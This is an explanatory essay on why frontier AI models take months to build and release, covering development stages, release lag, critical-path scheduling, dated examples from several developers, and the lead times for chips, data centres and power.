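# Why frontier AI models take so long to build, and how that affects when they are released

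## What has to happen before a frontier model can be released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It is a large neural network, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that writes text and code, answers questions and carries out tasks on a computer. Developers build it in stages by training it on very large amounts of data, rather than programming it line by line. These stages require specialised staff and a great deal of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with contributions from more than 100 experts, estimates that acquiring these resources for a leading system, starting from scratch, costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

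Frontier companies publish little about how they organise this work, so the best accounts come from open projects. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models. The flagship has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss public supercomputing centre and its partners trained Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. These projects are a good guide to the order of the steps and to who depends on whom, but not to the scale at which the largest companies work.

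### From chips to release

Before training can start, infrastructure staff must secure a building, electricity, a fast network and specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). OpenAI has said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A data centre of that size needs nearly a gigawatt of power. The infrastructure team therefore wants an early estimate of the model's size from the researchers, who have usually not settled the design by then.

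Meanwhile the researchers run small experiments on machines they already have. In a typical experiment, called an ablation, they change one feature of a small model and compare the result with an unchanged copy. The K2 Team used such tests to choose its batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. The team had planned on about 67 million tokens (words or parts of words) and tested scaled-down versions of that batch size on three small models. Halving the batch lowered the training error by 3 to 5 percent. On text held back from training, the gain was about 1 percent or less, and one of the three models did very slightly worse. The team still halved the batch size for its flagship model. Decisions that affect an entire training run often rest on evidence about this strong, and the researchers depend on the evaluation team for tests that can distinguish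 good changes from bad ones at small scale.

A data team collects and filters web pages, code and scientific text, generates synthetic text, and converts everything into tokens. The team depends on the researchers for a recipe (how much code, how much mathematics) and on the infrastructure team for storage. For Apertus, the final conversion of the whole dataset took only about 60 node-hours (a node is one server in the cluster), but it loaded the shared storage so heavily that other users temporarily lost access to part of it. On another occasion, web crawling from the computing centre looked so much like an attack that outside internet providers raised alerts.

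Before committing the full budget, a careful developer does smaller training runs, called de-risking runs, to find faults. Hugging Face's rule is to change nothing without first testing that the change helps. The company used 161,280 GPU-hours on ablations, debugging and an unplanned restart, compared with 276,480 on the main run. The testing did not prevent the restart, which came after the model had processed a trillion tokens. Some faults appear only at full size. The Apertus engineers found that a piece of NVIDIA software occasionally crashed jobs as they started. The crashes became more likely as a job used more chips, until almost every start failed at large scale, so a small test run could easily have missed the problem.

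Pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, cannot begin until the team has a design, data, working software and a stable cluster. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole dataset. Engineers watch the run and regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current state. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps and went back to an earlier one when the error jumped or hardware failed. On the flagship, it rewound by more than one checkpoint interval 40 times. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a usable assistant.

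Many developers now add a further phase, called mid-training, that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data. The K2 Team used it to increase the amount of text its flagship model can take in at once from roughly 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition. Two developers who do the same work may therefore give different dates for the end of pretraining, which affects measurements of how long each phase takes.

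Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training favours whatever scored well. Post-training needs the base model, but developers can prepare the tasks and scoring programs while pretraining is still running. The K2 Team trained five specialist models for its flagship in parallel, in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one model within minutes, and then trained the merged model further to fill gaps that testing had exposed. Sebastian Raschka, in *What are the main stages of building a large language model*, advises developers to keep the base checkpoint so that they can restart from it with a different recipe if the first one disappoints.

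Evaluation runs alongside all of this, and the final results help decide whether the model can be released. The evaluation team needs early checkpoints from the training teams, which may have to redo work because of what the tests find. The results can also change the conditions for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. At that level, OpenAI must put stronger safeguards in place during development as well as before release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks earlier, described work on safeguards at every stage of training.

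A trained model still has to run cheaply and fast for its users. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) treats quantization (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits) and inference (running the model to produce answers) as separate subjects from training. Inference engineers can start once they know the model's design, but they need the trained model to finish. Release also involves people who don't work on training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes a smaller model, credits legal and compliance staff, marketing staff, and product and project managers. A release can also happen in stages, as when OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first.

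### How one design choice reaches the other teams

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) credits separate groups for pretraining data, architecture, pretraining software, pretraining itself, post-training software, evaluation and infrastructure. The researcher Colin Raffel, in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that semi-isolated teams like these build many frontier models. The arrangement works well enough until one team changes something the others rely on.

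The K2 flagship, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters on any given token. Its predecessor had a different design, so the engineers had to lay the new model out across the hardware in a way they had not needed before. They spread the "experts" over the eight GPUs inside each server to keep the constant traffic between them on the fastest links.

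Software problems can also hold up training. The Apertus researchers chose a new activation function, a small mathematical operation that a network repeats in every layer. With some software versions, the standard tool for speeding up the code could not handle the function, and training would not start. Engineers at the computing centre had to write a GPU-level replacement, which further tuning made about 20 percent faster.

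Design changes can disrupt data work too. For its smallest model, meant for phones, the K2 Team cut the vocabulary to about a quarter of the usual size to save memory. The same text then took more tokens, so documents that the data team had prepared to fit the larger models' context window would have lost their ends. The team widened the window for that stage of training. Each of these repairs was modest, but each needed people from a second team at a time the first team had chosen, and hiring more people would not obviously remove that dependence.

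### Latency, frequency and the critical path

Development latency is the time from the decision to build a particular model to its public release. Release lag is the part of that time after pretraining ends. Lead time is the time from when a developer orders or starts building an input, such as chips or a data centre, to when the developer can use it. The release interval is the time between a developer's consecutive releases.

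The time it takes to build a model (its latency) can differ widely from the interval between releases, though people often confuse the two. A developer may need a year and a half for each model and still release one every few months if it has several under way, just as a university with a three-year degree graduates a class every year. Frequent releases are therefore not evidence that any one model was built quickly.

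The fifth term, critical path, comes from project management. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines it as the longest-duration path through the sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest possible finish date. An activity off the path has slack (the guide also calls it float), which is the amount of time it can slip before it delays the finish date.

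The schedule below is invented. The durations are round numbers chosen to make the logic easy to follow and are not estimates for any real model. Month 0 is when the developer decides to build the model.

| Step (invented example) | Must wait for | Length in months | Runs from month | Slack in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, building, power | nothing | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Small experiments, on older machines | nothing | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 |
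| Data preparation | small experiments | 5 | 4 to 9 | 1 |
| Tasks and scoring for post-training | small experiments | 6 | 4 to 10 | 5 |
| De-risking runs | chips, data | 2 | 10 to 12 | 0 |
| Pretraining | de-risking runs | 3 | 12 to 15 | 0 |
| Post-training | pretraining, tasks and scoring | 2 | 15 to 17 | 0 |
| Preparing to serve users | pretraining | 2 | 15 to 17 | 1 |
| Final evaluation | post-training | 1 | 17 to 18 | 0 |
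| Release | final evaluation, serving | – | 18 | – |

The steps add up to 35 months of work, but many of them overlap, so the model comes out after 18. The critical path runs from the chips through the de-risking runs, pretraining and post-training to the final evaluation. Development latency is 18 months, the lead time for chips is 10, and the release lag is 3.

Now suppose a new tool lets the data team finish in two months instead of five. The data is ready in month 6 but sits idle until the chips arrive in month 10, so release stays in month 18. But saving a month on pretraining would bring release forward by a month.

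Shortening a step on the critical path also helps only up to a point. If the chips arrive one month sooner, release moves to month 17. If they arrive ten months sooner, and so are already in place on the day of the decision, release is still in month 17, because the de-risking runs now have to wait for the data. Experiments and data preparation have become the longest chain. The data tool, which would not have changed the release date on its own, now saves three months, so the two improvements together bring release to month 14. We can therefore infer little about release dates from a claim that some technology makes one step several times faster unless we know what else the developer was waiting for.

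Real projects don't follow the table exactly. The K2 Team changed the data mix for its flagship model partway through pretraining, so not every decision about data had to be final at the start. Test results send teams back to steps they thought they had finished. And two steps that could overlap may still have to happen one after the other if they need the same people or chips.

It is still unclear how long each step takes in practice. Published figures tend to cover only the hours when machines were running. The training timeline in *K2-Horizon*, for example, leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team was preparing data, running ablations or waiting in a queue for the cluster. In a schedule like the one above, those gaps could determine the release date.

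The total time from start to release affects when the public sees a model, but not necessarily the pace of progress. If the hypothetical developer starts a new model every six months and takes 18 months to release each one, it releases a model every six months from month 18 onwards. Cutting the 18 months to 12 would bring every release forward by six months but leave the interval between releases unchanged. The pace would change only if finishing one model sooner changed the next, for instance because the developer learned lessons in time to use them or because its staff used the finished model to help build its successor. Staff may already be using the model this way well before its public release.

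## How long does it take from plan to release?

Frontier companies have given only occasional dates from their models' development, usually while making some other point. Two smaller developers of open models have described recent projects in enough detail to show how the time was spent.

### Dates from the large companies

GPT-4 is now an old model, but it is still the clearest case from a large company. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model finished training in August 2022. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reported its release on 15 March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI has also given two other figures for roughly the same period. Its product page, *GPT-4* (2023), mentions six months spent making the model safer, while its technical paper, as quoted on LifeArchitect's tracking page, *GPT-4*, counts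 eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Each figure differs from the seven-month gap by a month, but they need not conflict, because the safety work may have filled only part of the gap, and the count of eight includes both August and March.

"Finished training" is also a loose phrase, because OpenAI kept improving the model after August and released a somewhat different version. The most natural reading is that pretraining had ended. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the end of pretraining about seven months before release, which on this reading is GPT-4's release lag.

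Buck also discusses o1, an OpenAI model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024, but the work behind it, known as Q*, had existed inside the company since at least November 2023. Buck says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. That seems a little strong, because the ten months run from a research result to a product, and so include the time spent turning a promising method into a trained model. They therefore don't measure the lag between finishing the model and releasing it. They may not cover the whole project either, since the research could have begun well before November.

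In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, so roughly between January and April 2024. The gap between training and release is unclear because Anthropic released one version of the model in June 2024 and an upgrade under the same name in October, and Amodei did not specify which he meant or whether "training" included post-training. The gap could be as short as two months, if training ended in April and he meant the June version, or as long as nine, if it ended in January and he meant the October version. An early training date also supported his argument that the Chinese company DeepSeek had only come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

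In the same essay, Amodei dated the training of DeepSeek-V3 to November and December 2024. DeepSeek released the model around the end of December, which suggests a lag of a few weeks between training and release. However, Amodei was describing a competitor and acknowledged that outsiders could not determine everything about its models.

### Two open projects, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives a better view of the training itself. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished checkpoint. The researchers reported elapsed time because they thought it more representative than the usual single dollar figure, such as the $5.576 million in GPU-hours quoted for DeepSeek-V3.

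| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | GPUs in use | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first part | 512 | about 9.5 days |
| Pretraining, second part | 1,024 | 35 days |
| Mid-training, two runs in parallel | 512 each | about 1.5 days |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | about 1 day |
| Fine-tuning on example answers, four runs in parallel | 256 each | about 2 days |
| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 per run | several days |
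| Reinforcement learning | – | about 5 days |

The last three rows cover post-training, which took about nine days in all, some of it spent waiting. A full set of runs for the tuning on pairs of answers needed only about 18 hours of computing, but an unstable cluster stretched it over several days. The team also lost at least one of the five days of reinforcement learning to stability problems. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run on 224 GPUs for another 21 days, more than twice as long as all the original post-training, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

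The 56 days are short partly because the count starts after the researchers had developed their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. They then applied it quickly to the large model. Ettinger and colleagues warn that substantial changes or new research ideas could have lengthened the timeline considerably. The count also ends at evaluation, before any work on the release itself, so 56 days is roughly how long Ai2 needed to carry out a plan it already trusted.

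Other developers give GPU-hours, which are harder to turn into a schedule. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, lists 763 GPU-hours for the final reinforcement learning run, which would be about four days on 8 GPUs or twelve hours on 64. The list covers only the stages that led directly to the released model, not tests, discarded runs, retries or ablations, so even an exact conversion into days would miss much of the project.

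Arcee AI, an American start-up, has given one of the few accounts that begin with the decision to build a model. Its flagship, Trinity Large, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active at a time. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview with three company leaders, technology chief Lucas Atkins dates the decision to July 2025, just after Arcee released a 4.5-billion-parameter model. His team spent about two months choosing an architecture. Finding a large enough cluster also took a long time, and Arcee could not schedule everything else until it knew when it would have access.

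Before the main run for Trinity Large, Arcee AI trained two smaller models on 512 GPUs. Trinity Nano took a little over 30 days. Trinity Mini took about 45 and served as a trial run to reduce the risk of training the large model. Meanwhile, Arcee's partner DatologyAI was preparing data. *The Trinity Manifesto*, which Arcee published while Trinity Large was training, mentions a month of generating synthetic text on up to 2,048 GPUs.

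Despite the rehearsals, the first ten days of the full-size run went badly, Atkins recalls. The run looked healthy until around a trillion tokens, and then the division of work among the experts broke down. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes several fixes that each helped only for a while. With little time left, the team made six changes at once. The run recovered, but nobody had time to find out which change had worked.

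Arcee trained the base model in 33 days on 2,048 GPUs, according to The Decoder, which cites the company. It is unclear whether that figure includes the failed starts. For comparison, *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training a multilingual open model with 176 billion parameters took about 3.5 months on 384 GPUs of an earlier generation.

Arcee released Trinity Large Preview in January 2026, about six months after the decision. It had aimed for that month from early on, and it kept the date partly by doing only light post-training, since pretraining had used most of the cluster time. Sirovatka and colleagues call the Preview a preliminary release, and Atkins said at the time that the company still wanted to do a month of reinforcement learning. AI CERTS's *Arcee's Trinity Pushes Open Source Frontier* dates the public release of the fuller version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, to 1 April 2026. The project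 therefore took 33 days, six months or more than eight months, depending on where one starts and stops counting.

Even the longest of those figures excludes work that Arcee could skip because it or other developers had already done it. Arcee had thirteen people working on the model every day and years of experience in post-training other developers' models. It chose its training algorithm, Muon, largely because the Chinese model Kimi had been successfully trained with it, and it adapted a DeepSeek method for balancing the experts. A company at the frontier would have fewer published results to copy, so it would probably need longer to settle its design.

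### What a knowledge cutoff reveals

When a developer gives no training dates, outsiders often use the knowledge cutoff instead, which is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. A model cannot learn from text that does not yet exist, so the training stage that used the newest text must have ended after the cutoff.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI at the time called its largest model for chat, is the usual example. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives its cutoff as October 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) is dated 27 February 2025, about 16 months later. If the pretraining data end in October 2023, pretraining finished after that, so the release lag was less than 16 months. It could have been 14 months or two. Development latency can't be bounded from the cutoff, because OpenAI could have decided to build the model before or after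 October 2023.

GPT-4 shows how far off the measure can be. LifeArchitect's page lists September 2021 as the end of its training data, which is 18 months before release and more than twice the release lag. The same page gives May 2022 as the start of training. If both dates are right, OpenAI froze the data about eight months before training began. The start date comes from a secondary source and should be treated as an estimate. If it is right, training began ten months before release, so even a few months of preparation would bring GPT-4's development latency to a year or more.

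DatologyAI produced more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models, mostly by rephrasing existing web pages. When a model rewrites a 2022 page in 2025, the new text still contains mostly old facts. A developer can therefore prepare data shortly before training and still end up with a model that seems to know little about the past year.

Developers can also add fresh data late, in mid-training or post-training. The cutoff then reflects one of those stages, and pretraining may have ended earlier. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives its cutoff as April 2024, the end of the training period that Amodei's remark implies. He had expected a date near the beginning. Anthropic may have added recent data towards the end, or Amodei's dates may have been approximate. The model may also be wrong, since models can give false answers about their own training.

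Reusing a base model causes a different error. DeepSeek added reinforcement learning to V3 and released the result, R1, a few weeks later. Arcee's Thinking model came from the same pretraining run as its Preview and appeared more than two months later. The Thinking model skipped pretraining, the longest stage of training, but counting from the cutoff would make Arcee seem to have become two months slower.

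### Has the release lag shortened since GPT-4?

The table below brings the dates together. "History" marks models released before mid-2025, whose timelines may not reflect current practice.

| Model | Period | Interval measured | Length | Who supplies the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | History | Training run | About 3.5 months | *BLOOM* |
| GPT-4 | History | End of training to release | About 7 months | OpenAI; Kahn for the release |
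| o1 | History | Earliest known research to release | At least 10 months | Buck |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | History | Training to release | 2 to 9 months, depending on the reading | Amodei for the training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | History | Training to release | Probably a few weeks | Amodei, about a competitor |
| GPT-4.5 | History | Knowledge cutoff to release | About 16 months | *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*; OpenAI for the release |
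| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2025 | Start of training to evaluation | About 56 days | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 2025 | Additional reinforcement learning | 21 days | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Trinity Large, base model | 2025–26 | Training run | 33 days | The Decoder, citing Arcee |
| Trinity Large Preview | 2025–26 | Decision to release | About 6 months | Interconnects, interviewing Arcee |
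| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 2025–26 | Decision to release | 8 to 9 months | Interconnects; AI CERTS for the release |

Only the last two rows measure development latency, and both describe the same project at a small company. The other rows start and end at such different points that an average would be meaningless. Most of the dates come from the developers themselves, who choose what to disclose and seldom define their terms. The evidence indicates that Ai2 and Arcee each trained a substantial base model in one to two months, and that a lean team that borrowed heavily from published work went from decision to preview in half a year. It is not enough to estimate how long a frontier company takes in 2026.

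The dates suggest that release lag alone may have shortened. It was seven months for GPT-4, a few weeks for DeepSeek-V3 and, on the most natural reading of Amodei's remark, two to five months for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arcee's lag was also short. The company began two months of design work in July, then trained Trinity Mini for 45 days, and was still training Trinity Large after releasing Mini. The lag before Large's January release was therefore two or three months at most, and probably much less.

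Buck believes that, because of competition, companies now release models fairly soon after training and evaluation. He thinks OpenAI probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He also estimates that access to a company's private information is worth about as much as seeing public and semi-public information 2.5 months early. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he would like a proper survey. The estimate is only a loose guide to release lag, because it also covers information about safety methods and how companies work internally. Even for Mythos, which Anthropic was holding back from release when Buck wrote, the company published test results a month after it began using the model internally.

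The trend is uncertain. No company in the table has a reliable lag for both 2023 and a recent model, so the apparent change could reflect differences between companies. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's next entry after o1, could have had a shorter or longer lag than GPT-4. The end of pretraining has also become a less useful starting point as developers have added more training after it. Arcee could report a short lag because it released a model it considered unfinished, while a company that completed its reinforcement learning before release would have a longer lag even if it worked just as fast. Finally, a lag can be measured only after a model is released, so the models that companies hold back longest are the last to appear in the data.

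The typical release lag has probably fallen since GPT-4, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A shorter lag does not imply a shorter development latency, since a company could release its models sooner after pretraining but spend longer on chips, data and experiments beforehand. Buck thinks the trend could reverse. A company confident of its lead, perhaps because its AI systems were speeding up its research, would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own staff.

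## How long does it take to get enough computing power?

Arcee needed 2,048 GPUs to train Trinity Large, and it could not schedule the rest of the project until it knew when it would have them. A frontier company may need fifty times as many. At that scale, it often has to wait while someone builds a building, supplies it with electricity or makes the chips. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, estimated how long each of these steps takes.

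| What the developer needs | Its investment in computing | Lead time | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About none | The machines are already running |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year | Negotiation and delivery |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years | Construction |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Construction and electricity supply |
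| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years | Delivery and set-up of specialised machines |
| A new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years | Permits, construction and early production |

The second column gives the developer's total investment in computing, not the price of the item in the first column. An AI company that invests $300 billion in computing needs so many chips that someone has to build a chip factory, though it doesn't have to be the AI company.

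### What causes each wait

Cloud companies can rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips almost immediately. Google Cloud asks for six hours to three days' notice, according to Epoch AI. A thousand modern chips running for two months can complete a training run of roughly the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek-V3's.

Developers that want tens of thousands of chips tend to buy them, which means negotiating at length and then waiting for delivery. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for its successor, the H100. A developer that wants hundreds of thousands of chips often needs a new data centre as well.

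Electricity becomes a separate problem at around a million chips, which need more than a gigawatt. The largest American power plants, with outputs of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI chose a figure near the low end of that range because it expected demand from AI companies to overcome some of the usual obstacles, and builders to work on several parts of a large site at once. That may not always be possible, because the other buildings have to wait if builders use the first one to find faults in the design.

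The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced one to two million H100 chips in 2024, perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of what a $300 billion investment would require. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. The machines, which come largely from one Dutch company, ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then has to install them and raise the share of its chips that work. Constructing a new factory in the United States takes two and a half to three years alone, and permits can add several more. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI thought they would be less of an obstacle in the political climate of 2025.

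These waits can overlap, since a developer can order chips while the builders are still at work.

### How long would a trillion-dollar cluster take?

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. The figures in its table give a slightly higher rate, about 1.2 years per tenfold increase in investment. A new factory has a lead time four years longer than a typical chip purchase and requires a little more than a thousand times the investment.

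Epoch AI then applied the rule to OpenAI. It estimated that the company's computing hardware was worth over $15 billion and was growing 2.2-fold each year. The growth rate is based on only two figures, spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

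The rule alone can't explain a five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps. At one year per step, a project at the end of that growth takes about 1.8 years longer than one at the beginning. If we count that extra time once, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2032.

The other three years depend on how investors behave. Epoch AI argued that they would not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because overestimating the returns would be ruinously expensive. It pointed to the disbelief Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors would instead pay for one stage, wait to see what the resulting models earned, and then decide about the next. Under that assumption, a delay to one stage also postpones every later stage, so the delays add up.

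Their total depends on the number of stages. In Epoch AI's example, investors expand tenfold at each stage, but stages that large would not be enough to reach 2035. The table below uses Epoch AI's starting figure, growth rate and one-year rule, and starts in mid-2025. It is a reconstruction, because Epoch AI described its method only briefly.

| How the extra lead time counts | Total delay | $1 trillion reached |
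|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | Late 2030 |
| Once, at the end | 1.8 years | 2032 |
| At every tenfold stage | Up to 2.6 years | 2033 |
| At every 2.2-fold stage (one year's growth on the old trend) | 4 to 6 years | About 2035 or 2036 |

The 2035 date depends on investors expanding in five or six small stages and waiting for the results of each. If they fund the next stage before the last one has paid off, or make the stages larger, the delay shrinks towards two years.

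The one-year rule is also uncertain. Towards the end of the essay, Epoch AI refers to eight months per tenfold increase, and considers four months plausible. If the delay to the cluster is counted once, it would be about fifteen months at the eight-month rate, or about seven months at the four-month rate.

Epoch AI raised several other objections to its own argument. Investors might learn to judge a model's economic value before its release, for example from better benchmarks. Developers might apply for permits before they have funding, and governments might pay for a crash programme. Robots and AI systems might eventually speed up construction, though Epoch AI called this very speculative. It also thought it might have missed some causes of delay, such as the time needed to train enough construction and factory workers. It was confident that lead times would lengthen, but much less sure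 by how much.

The projection also covers all of a company's computing hardware, and a single training run uses only part of it. Epoch AI thought that developers could keep increasing training computing power fivefold each year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their hardware. A slowdown in construction would therefore not affect the largest training runs right away, though it could limit experiments sooner.

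### What companies have built

The best-known exception to the estimates is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024 to train its Grok 3 model. xAI first tried to get the capacity from Oracle's cloud business, then decided that building its own would be faster. It finished the first phase, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI considered one to two years more typical for a project of that size. xAI built on the site of a former Electrolux factory, which may have saved some of the usual preparation.

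Its second site in the area, Colossus 2, is a better test of whether xAI can repeat that speed. xAI bought the site in March 2025 and began operating it in January 2026, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic заплатит SpaceX $45 млрд за аренду ИИ-мощностей xAI*. Ten months is again shorter than Epoch AI's estimate. Musk claimed a capacity of one gigawatt, but satellite images from January showed enough cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts, so the site appears to have opened well before reaching its announced size.

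xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines for its data centres. Generating power on site is a way around the queue for a grid connection, but it carries legal risks. Opponents have sued xAI and one of its subsidiaries for allegedly running 27 turbines illegally.

Two larger projects show how widely the plans vary. In 2025 the data centre company Crusoe aimed to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts during 2026, two years after construction began. Meta expected to complete Hyperion, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, after four to five years. Only Abilene fits Epoch AI's estimate of two to three years for a very large site. But companies can use the first buildings while work continues on the rest, so the wait for computing power is shorter than the completion dates suggest. OpenAI has already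 trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, which is probably the Abilene campus.

Long waits use up a chip's useful life. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that developers kept using chip designs to train the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release, based on five designs released since NVIDIA's V100. A developer that chose its chips at the start of a two-year construction project would lose about half of that time before switching them on. It makes more sense to start with the building and the power supply, and to choose the chips later.

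Difficulty securing electricity has caused delays in 2026. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that in September Oracle invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a company when events outside its control prevent it from fulfilling a contract. Oracle was working on a campus in New Mexico that would provide computing power for OpenAI, but opposition from environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had made it harder to secure electricity. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that Anthropic has told investors that opponents of data centres are becoming better organised and coordinating across jurisdictions. Partly for this reason, Anthropic plans to build more outside the United States.

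Regulators are also reconsidering the rules for connecting data centres to the grid. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. New rules could shorten the wait, but they could also require developers to pay for more of the network first. Anthropic had already promised in February to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need.

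Chip production is also hard to expand quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports Anthropic's warning that most of the world's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that a new factory takes four to five years, but doesn't confirm it.

### Renting capacity that already exists

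Anthropic has avoided much of the wait by renting a data centre that another company had finished. It had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but Amodei told a developer conference that they grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic ran short of computing power and had to limit its customers' usage.

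Six months earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic had said that it would spend $50 billion building data centres in Texas, New York and elsewhere with its partner Fluidstack. Banker's *Anthropic ще инвестира 50 млрд. долара в нови AI центрове в САЩ* (2025) reported that these would open in stages from 2026, which was too gradual to deal with a sudden shortage.

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the original Colossus site. It expected to have access to more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs within the month. Epoch AI estimates that building a data centre on that scale typically takes one to two years.

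The contract also shows that developers can rent on a much larger scale than in Epoch AI's table, which associates renting with investments below $30 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

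The two companies expanded the arrangement several times. In September, a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the maximum spending at $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In October Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the American public. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic agrees to spend up to $120.5 billion "over terms extending into 2029". The monthly fee rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX's AI subsidiary, now called SpaceXAI, has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. So the first 300 megawatts were due within weeks of the original announcement, while the full capacity will take about seven months.

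Anthropic could move this quickly because xAI had already spent the time building Colossus 1 and was not fully using it. ServerNews reports that xAI used Colossus 1 much less intensively than is normal in the industry and lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. xAI therefore had a good reason to find a tenant. Few companies have hundreds of megawatts to spare, and Anthropic is not the only company looking. robonomics reports in *SpaceX* that Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs.

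Rented capacity is also easier to lose than owned capacity. The $120.5 billion is a maximum, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can end the relevant agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose some of the capacity as early as April. That is a serious limitation for a developer that needs a year or more to build a model.

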